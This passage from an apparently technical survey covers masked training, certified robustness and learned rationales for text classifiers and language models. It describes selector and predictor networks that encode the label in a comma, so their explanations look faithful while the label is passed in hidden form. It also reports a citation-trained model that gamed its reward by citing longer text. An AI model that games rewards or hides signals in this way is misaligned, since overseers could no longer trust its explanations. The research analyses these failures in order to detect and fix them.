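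The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for newer ones. Mayne and colleagues suggest a cause that could persist, which is that common training methods do not reward a model for predicting what it would answer in a separate conversation. Until some method does, a model's list of decisive words is best treated as a guess, which can be tested by removing those words and giving the model the remaining text in a new conversation.

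## Training classifiers on masked inputs

Li and colleagues kept their classifier fixed, but later work used masks to change the classifier. When some words of a training text are hidden, it is hard to choose what the classifier should output for the remaining text, since the words that justified its label may be gone. Researchers have variously trained classifiers to keep the original label, to become unsure, or to give an answer that provably stays the same when a few words are removed.

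### Keeping the label

In counterfactual training, Hase and colleagues add a masked copy of each text to its training batch. The copy keeps the original label and a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens. They had objected that training does little to determine a model's output on masked texts, and adding such texts to the training data addresses this directly. It also limits the freedom that Hsia and colleagues' wrapper exploited, because classifiers that agree on complete texts now have to fit the masked ones too.

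Keeping the label can look like a mistake. If a copy of "not bad" hides "not", the classifier trains on "bad" with the label "positive". But it also trains on many other copies. Suppose 80 per cent of the copies that show only "bad" come from negative reviews, and the classifier gives "negative" a probability of *s* for all of them. Its average loss is

−0.8 log *s* − 0.2 log(1 − *s*)

which is lowest at *s* = 0.8. Training therefore pushes the output towards the share of such fragments that have each label. Hase and colleagues defend the unchanged labels on these grounds: an ideal model would base its answer on the visible words and allow for what the hidden ones might have been.

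The table shows what happened to BERT classifiers on six data sets. The last two columns are in percentage points and use words chosen by parallel local search, the best of the search methods:

| Data set | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.8 → 85.1 | 88.0 → 86.2 | −1.7 → 14.2 |
| BoolQ | 74.2 → 73.8 | 72.8 → 47.8 | −1.2 → −3.5 |
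| Evidence Inference | 58.8 → 57.4 | 56.3 → 38.7 | −20.8 → −20.3 |
| FEVER | 89.7 → 89.7 | 37.7 → 24.1 | −2.0 → −3.7 |
| MultiRC | 69.0 → 67.8 | 40.0 → 27.0 | −10.2 → −9.8 |
| SST-2 | 92.9 → 92.4 | 56.3 → 49.3 | −0.9 → 2.7 |

Classifiers trained on masked inputs were on average 0.7 points less accurate than ordinary ones on complete texts, but up to 22.9 points more accurate on SNLI texts with random tokens missing. After this training, the only clear difference remaining between replacement rules was a 2.23-point gap between blocked attention and zero vectors when 80 per cent of the tokens were missing.

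Training on masked inputs often made the explanation scores worse, and comprehensiveness fell on every data set. Hase and colleagues still count this as progress. When masked texts are unfamiliar to a classifier, a search can more easily find a deletion that sends its confidence to 0 or 1, so some of the ordinary classifier's high scores came from this unfamiliarity. Its better scores are therefore not a good reason to prefer it.

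This is plausible, but the lower scores don't prove it. A classifier that had learned to spread its reliance over more words would also lose less confidence when a few of them were removed, so the scores could reflect a real change in the model rather than a cleaner measurement of the same behaviour. Hase and colleagues also say they cannot guarantee that their method removes the influence of random seeds, and they leave this to later work.

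The lower comprehensiveness suggests that a search for flip sets would need more deletions, although the researchers did not count label changes. They also masked at least half the tokens in every copy, whereas a three-word flip set removes only 2.5 per cent of a 120-word review. A developer who plans to search for flip sets should probably add copies with only a few words missing.

The training masks are also random, whereas a search chooses which words to delete. Training on the masks that a search would choose could take up to 1,000 times as many passes through the model. Hase and colleagues tried something like this, but only in the last round of training. The chosen words kept changing as the model changed. The scores were sometimes close to those of ordinary classifiers, which suggests that the models had become less robust than those trained on random masks.

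Retraining isn't the only option, since Sridhar and colleagues' MCal corrects the scores of a finished model instead.

### Being unsure

Feng and colleagues chose the opposite target. Nobody can answer the question "did", so they wanted the model to lose confidence when that was all it saw. They ran input reduction on every training text and collected the shortest versions. They then fine-tuned the model to maximise

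Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum rewards a high probability for the correct label y on each complete text x. The second rewards high entropy on each reduced text x̃. Entropy, written H, is −Σ *p* log *p* over the labels and measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. With three labels, it is 1.10 when all are equally likely and 0.11 when their probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The constant λ, which was 0.001 or less, weights the second sum.

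Fine-tuning left accuracy on complete texts almost unchanged, and input reduction could no longer shorten the texts as far:

| Task | Model accuracy | Average words left after reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a paragraph) | 77.4 → 78.0 | 2.27 → 4.97 |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 85.7 → 85.7 | 1.50 → 2.20 |
| VQA (questions about a picture) | 61.6 → 61.5 | 2.30 → 2.87 |

The question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on had previously shrunk to "did", but now it shrank to "spend Astor money on ?". The model's confidence in its answer to the shortened question fell from 0.91 to 0.52.

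People also found the new fragments easier. Their score on the reduced questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6 on SQuAD and from 40.6 to 51.9 on VQA. On SNLI it rose by 4.7 points for pairs in which one sentence follows from the other and by 3.3 for contradictions, but fell by 2.2 for pairs labelled "neither".

Some of this gain may come from the extra words. A fairer measure is how often people preferred the model's fragment to a random one of the same length. That share rose from 53.7 to 62.8 per cent on SQuAD and hardly changed on VQA. It rose by 7 to 8 points on each type of SNLI pair, but only to 50.6 per cent, which is chance, for pairs in which one sentence follows from the other. Many of the fragments still made little sense to people.

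Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned models on texts cut at random to the same lengths, but this improved neither accuracy nor the length of the reduced texts. The gains therefore came from training on the particular fragments that had left the model overconfident. If the model had merely learned to be less confident on short texts, random fragments would have worked just as well.

### Where the targets conflict

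The two targets agree on a fragment that carries no information, provided the labels are equally common. Elsewhere they can pull a classifier in opposite directions. Here are the probabilities of "positive" that each would favour for some heavily masked film reviews, with invented shares:

| Words left | Share of such fragments from positive reviews | Target when keeping the label | Target when being unsure |
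|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "of" | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "the", "of", mostly positive data | 80% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| "masterpiece" | 95% | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Keeping the original label makes more sense when the researcher has masked the words deliberately. The researcher is then using the masked text to measure how much evidence the remaining words carry, and a word like "masterpiece" carries a lot. A classifier trained to be unsure about masked texts would understate that evidence. It might also lose confidence whenever a text looked masked, which would make almost any deletion seem important.

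Training a classifier to be unsure about fragments makes more sense when it will receive them in use and shouldn't act on them, as with a half-finished question. It is also reasonable when the leftover word is known to predict the label only by an accident of the data, like the cues in SNLI's second sentences. A classifier trained to keep the label on fragments will learn such cues even better.

### Masking keywords and their context

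*MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020) uses uncertainty more selectively, to stop classifiers from relying on a few keywords. A classifier that recognises news about Apple by the company's name may accept "I ate an apple this morning" as Apple news and miss an article that quotes Tim Cook but never names the company.

Their method has three steps:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way, and take as keywords the words to which it pays the most attention, ten times as many as there are labels.
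2. Mask each keyword with probability 0.5, and train the model to predict the hidden keywords from the rest of the text.
3. Separately, mask each of the other words with probability 0.9, and train the classifier to give every label the same probability.

The last two steps run alongside ordinary training on complete texts and have small weights. Moon and colleagues also tried keeping the label on texts with masked keywords, but predicting the keywords worked better.

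One test measured how well the classifier's confidence separated familiar texts from unfamiliar ones. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random familiar text gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. MASKER's largest gain for BERT came when the classifier was trained on newsgroup posts and the unfamiliar texts were film-review sentences, where AUROC rose from 87.0 to 98.6 per cent. With Amazon product reviews as the unfamiliar texts, it rose only from 85.4 to 87.0 per cent.

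MASKER also made classifiers more accurate on subjects they had not been trained on. A BERT model trained on food reviews was 67.6 per cent accurate on film-review sentences, and MASKER raised this to 80.0 per cent. Accuracy on food reviews stayed at 96.5 per cent. The gain was small for a model trained on long film reviews, which was already 92.9 per cent accurate on food reviews and reached 93.6 per cent with MASKER.

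However, the choice of keywords seems to have mattered little for the transfer from food to films. When Moon and colleagues used random words as keywords, step 2 alone gave 78.8 per cent and step 3 alone gave 79.5, close to the full method's 80.0. With real keywords, each step alone gave less than 76. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from training on masked text of almost any kind.

The keywords mattered more for spotting unfamiliar texts. On Amazon reviews, with a quarter of the product categories treated as familiar, AUROC was 80.6 without masking. Step 2 alone gave 80.5 with random words and 83.3 with keywords, and the full method reached 85.5.

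If the method works as intended, classifiers should have fewer single-keyword flip sets, because the context can support the label without the keyword. Moon and colleagues did not test this. Step 3 is also harder to justify for sentiment than for topics. "Apple" may refer to a fruit, but "astonishing" is fair evidence of a good review even when most of the surrounding words are missing.

### Voting over masked copies

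These training methods change how a classifier usually behaves, but they don't guarantee that deleting one word from a particular text will leave its label unchanged. Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee by taking a vote. It makes many copies of a text with random words missing, runs a base classifier on each copy and outputs the most common label. The base classifier is also trained on masked texts with their original labels, so that it can handle missing words.

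Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, apply this to text under the name RanMASK. Each copy of an *h*-word text shows *k* random words and has mask tokens in place of the others. Suppose an attacker replaces *d* words. The share of copies that show at least one of them is

Δ = 1 − C(*h* − *d*, *k*) / C(*h*, *k*)

where C(*h*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words from *h*. All the other copies are the same as before the attack, so they vote the same way. If the label started with a share μ of the votes, it keeps at least μ − Δ, and it is safe if that is more than half. For a 40-word text with four visible words and five replaced ones, Δ is 0.43, so the label needs about 93 per cent of the votes. Putting a mask token in place of a word counts as a replacement, so the guarantee also covers flip sets under that rule.

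Zeng and colleagues try to tighten the bound. An attack can take away only votes that the label had, so they multiply Δ by β, the share of the affected copies that had voted for the label. This is valid if β is computed for the words that the attacker replaces. But they estimate β as an average over random sets of words, and in practice they use μ as β.

For example, a ten-word review has 120 possible copies with three visible words, and "great" appears in 36 of them. Suppose the classifier labels all 36 "positive", along with 54 of the other 84, so μ is 0.75. For one replaced word Δ is 0.3, and with β also at 0.75 the formula gives 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.525, which certifies the label. But replacing "great" with "awful" could turn all 36 copies negative, leaving "positive" with 54 of 120 votes, or 0.45. The guarantee therefore seems weaker than stated. Setting β to 1 makes it safe and changes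 the result little when the vote is nearly unanimous.

With that reservation, these are the results for news articles sorted by topic and for film-review sentences. The median is the number of replaced words that the formula covers for at least half the texts:

| Words masked | News: accuracy | News: median | Films: accuracy | Films: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
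| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

Many words of an article point to its topic, so a tenth of the words is usually enough to identify it. The sentiment of a sentence may depend on one word, and when masking hides that word in most copies, the vote across the copies is no better than a guess.

RanMASK can also be tested without the formula, by running real attacks against it. TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms, cut an ordinary RoBERTa classifier's accuracy on news to 15.8 per cent and RanMASK's to 55.1 per cent. Part of the gain comes from counting the copies' votes, which gives the attacking program less information than averaging their scores. When Zeng and colleagues averaged the scores, accuracy under attack was 42.7 per cent.

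### From a certificate to flip sets

In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) delete words instead of masking them, removing each token from each copy of the input independently with probability *q*. They prove guarantees against insertions, deletions and substitutions, and the deletion guarantee has a short derivation.

Take a set of *r* words. With probability *q*ʳ, a random copy of the full text loses all of them, and it is then just like a random copy of the text without those words. If μ′ is the label's vote share for that shorter text, and *v* its share among copies that keep at least one of the *r* words, then

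μ = *q*ʳ μ′ + (1 − *q*ʳ) *v*

Since *v* cannot exceed 1,

μ′ ≥ 1 − (1 − μ) / *q*ʳ

The label is safe as long as the right-hand side is above one half. This gives the largest number of deletions that the certificate covers:

| Vote share for the label | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.7 | *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 6 | 21 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 10 | 37 |

If a certificate covers *r* deletions, deleting any *r* or fewer words leaves the voting classifier's label unchanged, so each of its flip sets has more than *r* words.

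A flip set found by a search gives an upper bound on the size of the minimum flip set, and a certificate adds a lower bound of *r* + 1. If a certificate covers three deletions and a search finds a flip set of four words, that set is a minimum flip set. Proving this by brute force for a 120-word review would mean testing 288,100 smaller sets. The certificate is consistent with the results on how hard the problem is, because its lower bound may be far below the true minimum.

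The guarantee applies only to the voting classifier, and the base classifier may still change its label when a single word is removed. The vote share is estimated from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. Voting also increases the computation needed for a search. SEDC needs up to 474 tests to find a four-word set in a 120-word review, and with 1,000 copies per test that is up to 474,000 runs of the base classifier.

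The large values in the table also require the vote to stay nearly unanimous when most of the text is missing. Huang and colleagues classified program files as harmful or harmless. Deleting 99.5 per cent of the bytes lowered accuracy only from 98.9 to 96.5 per cent, and the median certificate covered 137 changes of any kind. Few texts would still be classifiable after losing that much. *CERT-ED* (2024) adapted the method to language and, on four of five data sets, was more accurate than RanMASK and covered more altered texts.

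Long texts can lose a larger share of their words than short ones before the label becomes unclear, so a single deletion rate does not suit both. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the rate with the length of the text. On four language tasks, this raised the median number of altered texts covered by the method by up to 30 orders of magnitude, with little or no loss of accuracy. In a 100-token text with a vocabulary of 30,000, that increase amounts to only about five extra substitutions, because allowing one more can multiply the number of possible texts by hundreds of thousands or more. *RobustMask* (2025) extends random masking to models that rank documents, where an attacker alters a text to change its position.

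A larger certificate isn't always better, though. Huang and colleagues point out that "He likes cat" and "He hates cat" differ by one word, so a classifier certified to ignore any single substitution must get one of them wrong. Similarly, if a certificate for "not bad" covers deleting any one word, the classifier must give "bad" the same label.

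## Training models to select the words they use

Training on random masks helps a classifier handle missing words, but it doesn't show which words the classifier uses. A model can instead learn to choose the mask, by selecting some of the words and then classifying the text from those words alone. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced this design.

### Selecting first, predicting second

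The design uses two networks. The selector reads the whole text and samples a mask, as Li and colleagues' policy does. The predictor sees only the words that remain and outputs a label or a rating. Both networks train together to minimise

cost = prediction error + λ₁ × words kept + λ₂ × switches between keeping and removing

Nobody marks the right words for the selector, which learns from this cost by REINFORCE.

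Lei and colleagues set λ₁ between 0.0002 and 0.0004 and λ₂ to twice that. If λ₁ is 0.0003, the penalty for keeping a ten-word phrase from the middle of a review is 10 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0042. The penalty for keeping ten separate words is 10 × 0.0003 + 20 × 0.0006 = 0.015. A similar network that read complete reviews had an average squared error of about 0.009, with ratings scaled to run from 0 to 1, so the penalty for scattered words is large enough to outweigh a real gain in accuracy.

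They tested the design on beer reviews that rate appearance, smell and palate separately. In 994 of these reviews, people had marked which aspect each sentence discusses. The table gives the percentage of selected words that came from a sentence about the right aspect, when each method selected about 13 per cent of the words for appearance and 7 per cent for the other two:

| | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
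|---|---|---|---|
| Selector and predictor | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| SVM | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |

The measure is lenient, because any word from the right sentence counts, even "the". But the selector found these sentences from the ratings alone.

A search for flip sets explains a trained classifier that takes the whole text as input. In the models described in this section, a selector chooses which words to keep, and the predictor receives only those words. This doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, because the selector still receives the whole text, and a removed word can affect the label by changing which other words the selector keeps.

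### A comma that means "positive"

The two networks can exploit this. Suppose they classify these film reviews:

| Review | Correct label | Selector keeps | Predictor outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A slow start, but a great film." | positive | the comma | positive |
| "A great cast, but a dull film." | negative | the full stop | negative |

Each review has one comma and one full stop, so neither mark is evidence of sentiment. The selector predicts the label from the full text, then keeps the comma if the review is positive and the full stop if it is negative. The predictor only has to learn which mark stands for which label. If the selector classifies 95 per cent of reviews correctly, the predictor will be 95 per cent accurate too.

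The length penalty encourages the selector to signal the label with a token such as a comma, because keeping a comma adds less to the penalty than keeping "great film". The selection is as short as possible and always enough for the predictor to reproduce the label, so it does well on the usual tests. One way to detect this signaling is to delete "great" from the full review and run both networks again. If the label changes although the predictor never saw "great", the label depends on the selector's use of that word.

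*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) documents similar behaviour on beer reviews. In one experiment, the selector also received the label that an ordinary classifier had predicted from the full text. With a tenth of the words kept, accuracy rose from 82.1 to 87.1 per cent, close to the 87.6 per cent for complete reviews. But the share of selected words that matched human annotations fell from 86.1 to 68.4 per cent. From one negative review of a cloudy beer that "looks pretty gross", the selector kept only a full stop, "looks" and two instances of "no".

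### The complement penalty

The paper's remedy is a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the correct label from the words that the selector removed. The selector pays a penalty if this network does too well:

penalty = max(predictor's loss − complement predictor's loss + h, 0)

The constant h sets how much higher the complement predictor's loss must be for the penalty to be zero. Under the comma code, "great film" is among the removed words, so both predictors might give the correct label a probability of 0.95. Both losses are then 0.05, and with h = 0.5 the penalty is 0.5. If the selector keeps "great film" instead, the complement predictor may give the correct label a probability of only 0.5. Its loss is then 0.69, and the penalty falls to zero because 0.05 − 0.69 + 0.5 is negative.

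Training a selector against a complement predictor is similar to finding a flip set, since both concern what remains after the important words are removed. However, a flip set only has to change the label of a fixed classifier, while the complement predictor is trained on the remaining text and learns to use whatever evidence it contains. In the review with the words "great", "good" and "fun", removing "great" and "good" changes the toy classifier's label. A complement predictor could still learn that "fun" is more common in positive reviews, so the selector might have to keep all three words.

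The next test used only the sentences about a beer's appearance, and the selector kept eight words on average. The table compares the accuracy of predictions from the kept words with that of predictions from the removed words:

| | Kept words | Removed words |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Original design with penalty | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Selector also receives a label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
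| Selector also receives a label, with penalty | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The penalty made a large difference when the selector received a label, which is when a code is easiest to learn. But the removed words still predicted the label far better than chance (about 51 per cent), perhaps because eight words are too few to hold all the evidence.

The penalty doesn't entirely rule out a code, either. A selector could keep all the opinion words, plus a comma only in positive reviews, and the predictor could base its prediction on the comma alone.

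### Correlations that the data do not contain

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that training the selector and predictor together can create irrelevant cues even in clean data. For example, commas may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, but if the selector happens to keep them more often in positive ones, a kept comma predicts the label. Once the predictor learns this, training rewards the selector for keeping commas in positive reviews even more often. A small accidental difference can grow this way until the selector's choices signal the label to the predictor, regardless of what the selected words mean.

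Liu and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a selector to keep about 10 per cent of each beer review, with no reward for helping the predictor. A predictor trained on these selections reached about 95 per cent accuracy, close to that of a classifier trained on complete reviews. That classifier was only about 58 per cent accurate on the same selections. They conclude that the selections contained little real sentiment and that the predictor trained on them had learned irrelevant patterns.

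This comparison is weaker than it looks. The 95 per cent was measured on the training reviews, many of which the predictor may have memorised, since it did not generalise well to new ones. The 58 per cent comes from a classifier that had not been trained on fragments, and Hooker and colleagues' experiments with images show that such a model can fail even when the remaining input contains ample evidence.

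The proposed remedy provides a more direct test. It adds an attacker, a network that selects words from a text to make the predictor output the wrong label:

1. The attacker looks for words in a negative review that the predictor will label positive, and the reverse for positive reviews.
2. The predictor trains as usual on the selector's words, but also trains to give every label the same probability on the attacker's words.
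3. The two steps alternate.

If the predictor treats a comma as positive, the attacker can get a negative review classified as positive by selecting only a comma, which is easier to find there than genuine praise. The attacker succeeded very often against the ordinary design, which is good evidence that the predictor had learned cues that also occur in texts with the opposite label. After the extra training, the attacker succeeded only about half the time, roughly what random classification would give.

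Some negative reviews contain praise, and the attacker may select it. If the attacker selects "great" from negative reviews as often as the selector does from positive ones, the predictor trains on "great" with a target of 1 half the time and 0.5 the other half. Its output for "great" then settles at 0.75, so it still labels the word positive. If praise is more common in positive reviews, the output is higher.

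When the selector kept about a tenth of the words, the remedy raised their overlap with human annotations (F1) from 48.8 to 57.8 for beer appearance, from 63.7 to 66.6 for aroma and from 58.7 to 62.0 for palate. On hotel reviews about service, the overlap rose from 33.5 to 47.1, while accuracy fell from 97.5 to 97.0 per cent. A predictor can therefore be almost perfectly accurate whether or not the selector keeps the words people consider relevant.

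### One model instead of two

A code can develop only if the predictor learns from the selector's masks. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, avoid this by training the classifier on complete texts only. A single transformer outputs the label probabilities and, for each label, a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every token. Training then works as follows:

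1. Run the model on the full text, and train its label output in the usual way.
2. Use the mask for the correct label to make two altered texts. One blends the unselected tokens towards an uninformative embedding, such as that of the padding token, and the other does this to the selected tokens.
3. Run the same model on both altered texts.
4. Adjust the masks, but not the model's way of classifying altered texts, to reduce two losses.

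The first loss is the usual classification loss, computed on the selected tokens alone. The second is max(*p* − α, 0), where *p* is the probability of the correct label after the selected tokens are removed and α is a small constant. This is another complement penalty, except that the classifier itself computes *p* from the remaining text. Further terms favour short selections and long unbroken passages. Each token's score also spreads to its neighbours, making phrases easier to select.

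On long film reviews, the results were as follows. The deletion scores are averages over selections of 5 to 95 per cent of the tokens, and the last column measures agreement with human annotations:

| | Classification F1 | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency score (lower is better) | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.975 | 0.851 | −0.029 | 0.466 |
| Selector and predictor | 0.930 | 0.210 | −0.024 | 0.449 |
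| With complement predictor | 0.955 | 0.354 | 0.003 | 0.422 |
| Standard classifier, Shapley values | 0.965 | 0.827 | −0.029 | 0.390 |
| Standard classifier, LIME | 0.965 | 0.603 | 0.005 | 0.361 |

Brinner and Zarrieß attribute the small gain in classification over a standard model to chance variation between training runs. More importantly, classification didn't get worse, whereas it did with the older designs. On a harder task, matching abstracts in invasion biology to ten hypotheses, the single model again had the best comprehensiveness, 0.697 against 0.587 for Shapley values. Its sufficiency was worse, at 0.088 against −0.012.

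The single model's training losses closely resemble the two deletion scores, so it should do well on them, but Zhou and Shah's warning about methods that optimise their own test applies. Unlike the original design, the model doesn't restrict the classifier to the selected words. The classifier reads every word, and the mask is only used to explain its output. The objection about unfamiliar inputs also applies again, because the classifier never trains on masked texts.

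Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, also use one network for both jobs, but they do train it on masked texts. Their method, sufficient subset training (SST), aims for a small sufficient subset and minimises

prediction loss + λ × faithfulness loss + ξ × size loss

The faithfulness loss is low when the network gives the masked text the same label it gave the full text. The size loss is the sum of the mask values. The network keeps every word with a mask value of at least 0.5 and replaces the others with the mask token or with random words.

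The table compares SST using mask tokens with two methods applied to ordinary BERT classifiers. "Label preserved" is the share of texts that keep their label when mask tokens replace all the other words:

| | Film reviews: words kept | Film reviews: label preserved | SNLI: words kept | SNLI: label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 29.0% | 98.1% | 39.0% | 95.9% |
| Backward selection | 22.6% | 97.9% | 12.7% | 49.3% |
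| Anchors | 1.1% | 39.6% | 10.0% | 40.2% |

SST takes about a thousandth of a second per text, compared with 15 to 23 seconds for backward selection, and lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. On film reviews, though, speed is its main advantage, because backward selection found smaller subsets that were almost as reliable.

The subsets are also not very concise. With random replacement words, SST kept 49.7 per cent of the words in film reviews and 53.7 per cent in SNLI. In a test on images of digits, Bassan and colleagues found that the share of the input kept settles at 50 per cent when the size loss has almost no weight, because the mask output barely changes from its random starting point. The text figures are also close to 50 per cent, which suggests that something similar happened there.

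SST has no complement penalty, and the same network both chooses the mask and learns to classify the masked text. Nothing in its losses prevents the network from using a comma as a code for a class.

### What human rationales add

Telling the selector which words people consider relevant can discourage it from encoding the label in its choice of words. Training then replaces the length penalty with a penalty for each word on which the selector's mask and the human rationale disagree. *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) examines why this rarely makes classifiers much more accurate.

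They first gave trained BERT classifiers only the human rationales. On MultiRC, where the model judges whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct, accuracy rose from 68 to 74 per cent. A question about how many people Susan called shows why. The passage, about a birthday party, mentions five friends and then describes which of them can come. A model that chose its own words did not select the word "five" and rejected the correct answer. Given only the human rationale, it accepted the answer.

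Human rationales did not help on every dataset. Removing all words outside the rationales left accuracy about the same on FEVER and lowered it on e-SNLI. After extra training on the rationales, accuracy on e-SNLI rose to nearly 100 per cent, probably because the words annotators marked revealed the label. Annotators had received different instructions depending on the label.

Even on MultiRC, using only the rationale sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The classifier got 26 per cent of the texts wrong from the rationale alone, and it had got 27 per cent of those right from the full passage, so this happened in about 7 per cent of all texts. The reverse happened in about 13 per cent, which accounts for the net gain of six points.

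Omitting words from the human rationales did more harm than adding irrelevant ones. When Carton and colleagues removed about 40 per cent of each rationale at random, the benefit on MultiRC disappeared, but adding the same number of irrelevant words had a much smaller effect. On FEVER and e-SNLI, a selector would have to find more than 90 per cent of the words humans chose to gain anything. A loss that treats both kinds of error equally is therefore poorly suited to training the selector.

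Models trained on human rationales, the words people mark as justifying a label, became more accurate when the training penalised omissions more heavily, selected whole sentences, marked important words without hiding the rest, and ignored rationales that did not help the classifier. Accuracy rose by up to 3 per cent on MultiRC but only 0.4 per cent on e-SNLI. Human rationales are expensive to collect, so gains this small will often not justify the cost unless the explanations are useful in themselves.

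### Pruning clinical notes

A learned mask can also remove text that makes a classifier worse. In *Noise Pollution in Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2020), Xu, Hogan and colleagues tried to predict which kidney transplant patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They had records for only 2,060 patients, about 31 per cent of whom were readmitted. The notes were long and full of broken tables, and one type of note averaged more than 13,000 tokens per patient.

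With so little data, a simple classifier based on word counts did better than a version of BERT adapted to medical text. Xu and colleagues added a policy that processes the notes in short segments and decides whether to keep or prune each one, given what it has already kept. After the last decision, the classifier is applied to the remaining text. The policy's reward depends on the probability the classifier assigns to the correct outcome, with a bonus for pruning.

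The table shows how well the risk scores separated readmitted patients from the rest, measured by AUC (the same as AUROC, so guessing scores 50):

| Type of note | AUC without pruning | AUC with pruning | Segments pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 58.9 | 59.8 | 26% |
| Discharge summaries | 62.3 | 62.4 | 5% |
| History and examination | 59.4 | 60.6 | 19% |
| Selection committee reports | 59.3 | 60.2 | 23% |

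The gains are about one point or less, and the results for most types of note varied by 2 to 3 points between the five groups of test patients. The evidence that pruning improves prediction is therefore weak. There is stronger evidence that a fifth or a quarter of the text could be removed without making predictions worse.

The policy's choices about what to prune mostly make sense. It removed the remains of laboratory tables and lists of medicines, along with some text that doctors had copied from earlier notes, and kept written passages about patients' health, work and family. Without a strong reward for varying its choices, the policy soon settled on keeping everything.

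### Rewarding language models for better citations

Language models that answer questions about long documents often cite sentences in support of each statement. Such a citation is also a selection of text, and deleting the cited sentences can test it. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned this test into a training reward that needs no human labels. For a statement *r*, a document C and a set of cited sentences E, the reward has two parts:

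- The drop is log p(r | C) − log p(r | C \ E), which is large if the statement becomes less likely without the cited sentences.
- The hold is log p(r | E) − log p(r | C), which is high if the cited sentences alone keep the statement likely.

Adding them cancels the term for the full document:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C \ E)

Suppose the log-probability of a statement is −10 with the full document, −14 without the cited sentences and −11 with only those sentences. The drop is 4, the hold is −1 and the reward is 3.

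In one of Chuang and colleagues' examples, the model summarises a government report on data privacy. One statement draws on sentences 302, 303 and 306. The model's original citation left out 302 and wrongly included 305. They sampled further citations for the same statement and calculated the reward for each:

| Sentences cited | Reward |
|---|---|
| 302, 303, 306 | 0.578 |
| 303, 305, 306 (original) | 0.547 |
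| 303, 304, 308, 310, 311 | 0.461 |
| 303, 309, 311 | 0.375 |

Choosing the citation with the highest reward corrects both mistakes, though the margin is small.

They applied this to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had already trained to cite. On five tasks with long documents, GPT-4o judged whether the citations supported each statement and included only relevant sentences. Choosing the best of ten sampled citations raised the combined score (F1) from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model to prefer the better citations raised it to 77.9 without any extra sampling, and doing both raised it to 79.1. The answers were about as accurate as before. On one task, HotpotQA, using only the drop raised the score from 64.1 to 66.6, using only the hold raised it to 67.0, and using the full reward raised it to 68.8.

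The search for a flip set can stop when the label changes. The probability of a sentence-long statement falls gradually as text is removed, so it doesn't provide a similar point at which a citation contains enough. The reward also has no length penalty. Citing the entire document would give a reward of log p(r | C) minus the log-probability of the statement without the document, which could be very high. Chuang and colleagues therefore excluded most citations of more than 384 tokens.

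The better citations tended to be slightly longer, and the model still learned to cite more text instead of the right text. Average citation length grew from 84 to 153 tokens, and the score on HotpotQA fell to 60.5, below its starting value. Padding the rejected citations with random nearby sentences until both versions were equally long solved the problem. The score then rose to 71.5, with an average citation length of 106 tokens.

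The reward and GPT-4o's judgement also measure different things. If the model learned a fact during training, removing the sentence that states it may barely lower the probability of the statement, even though the citation is correct.

Two 2026 papers each adapt one half of the reward. *REFACT* applies the idea that the prediction should hold on the selected words alone, and rewards a model for citing facts that are enough to answer the question. *The Laws of Context Allocation* uses the drop after removal to measure how much a search system's answer depends on each document. It keeps the documents' identifiers fixed so that renumbering can't affect the result.

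*CARE-3D* (2026) rewards an agent for requesting useful evidence about a three-dimensional scene before it answers a question. It replaces the returned evidence with a placeholder and measures how far the probability of the correct answer falls, so evidence that supports a wrong answer earns little. A fixed bonus for each request would reward the agent even when the evidence was useless. The method also has to account for the agent's written reasoning, because it may already contain the conclusion and, if left in the text, could keep the answer likely after the evidence is removed.
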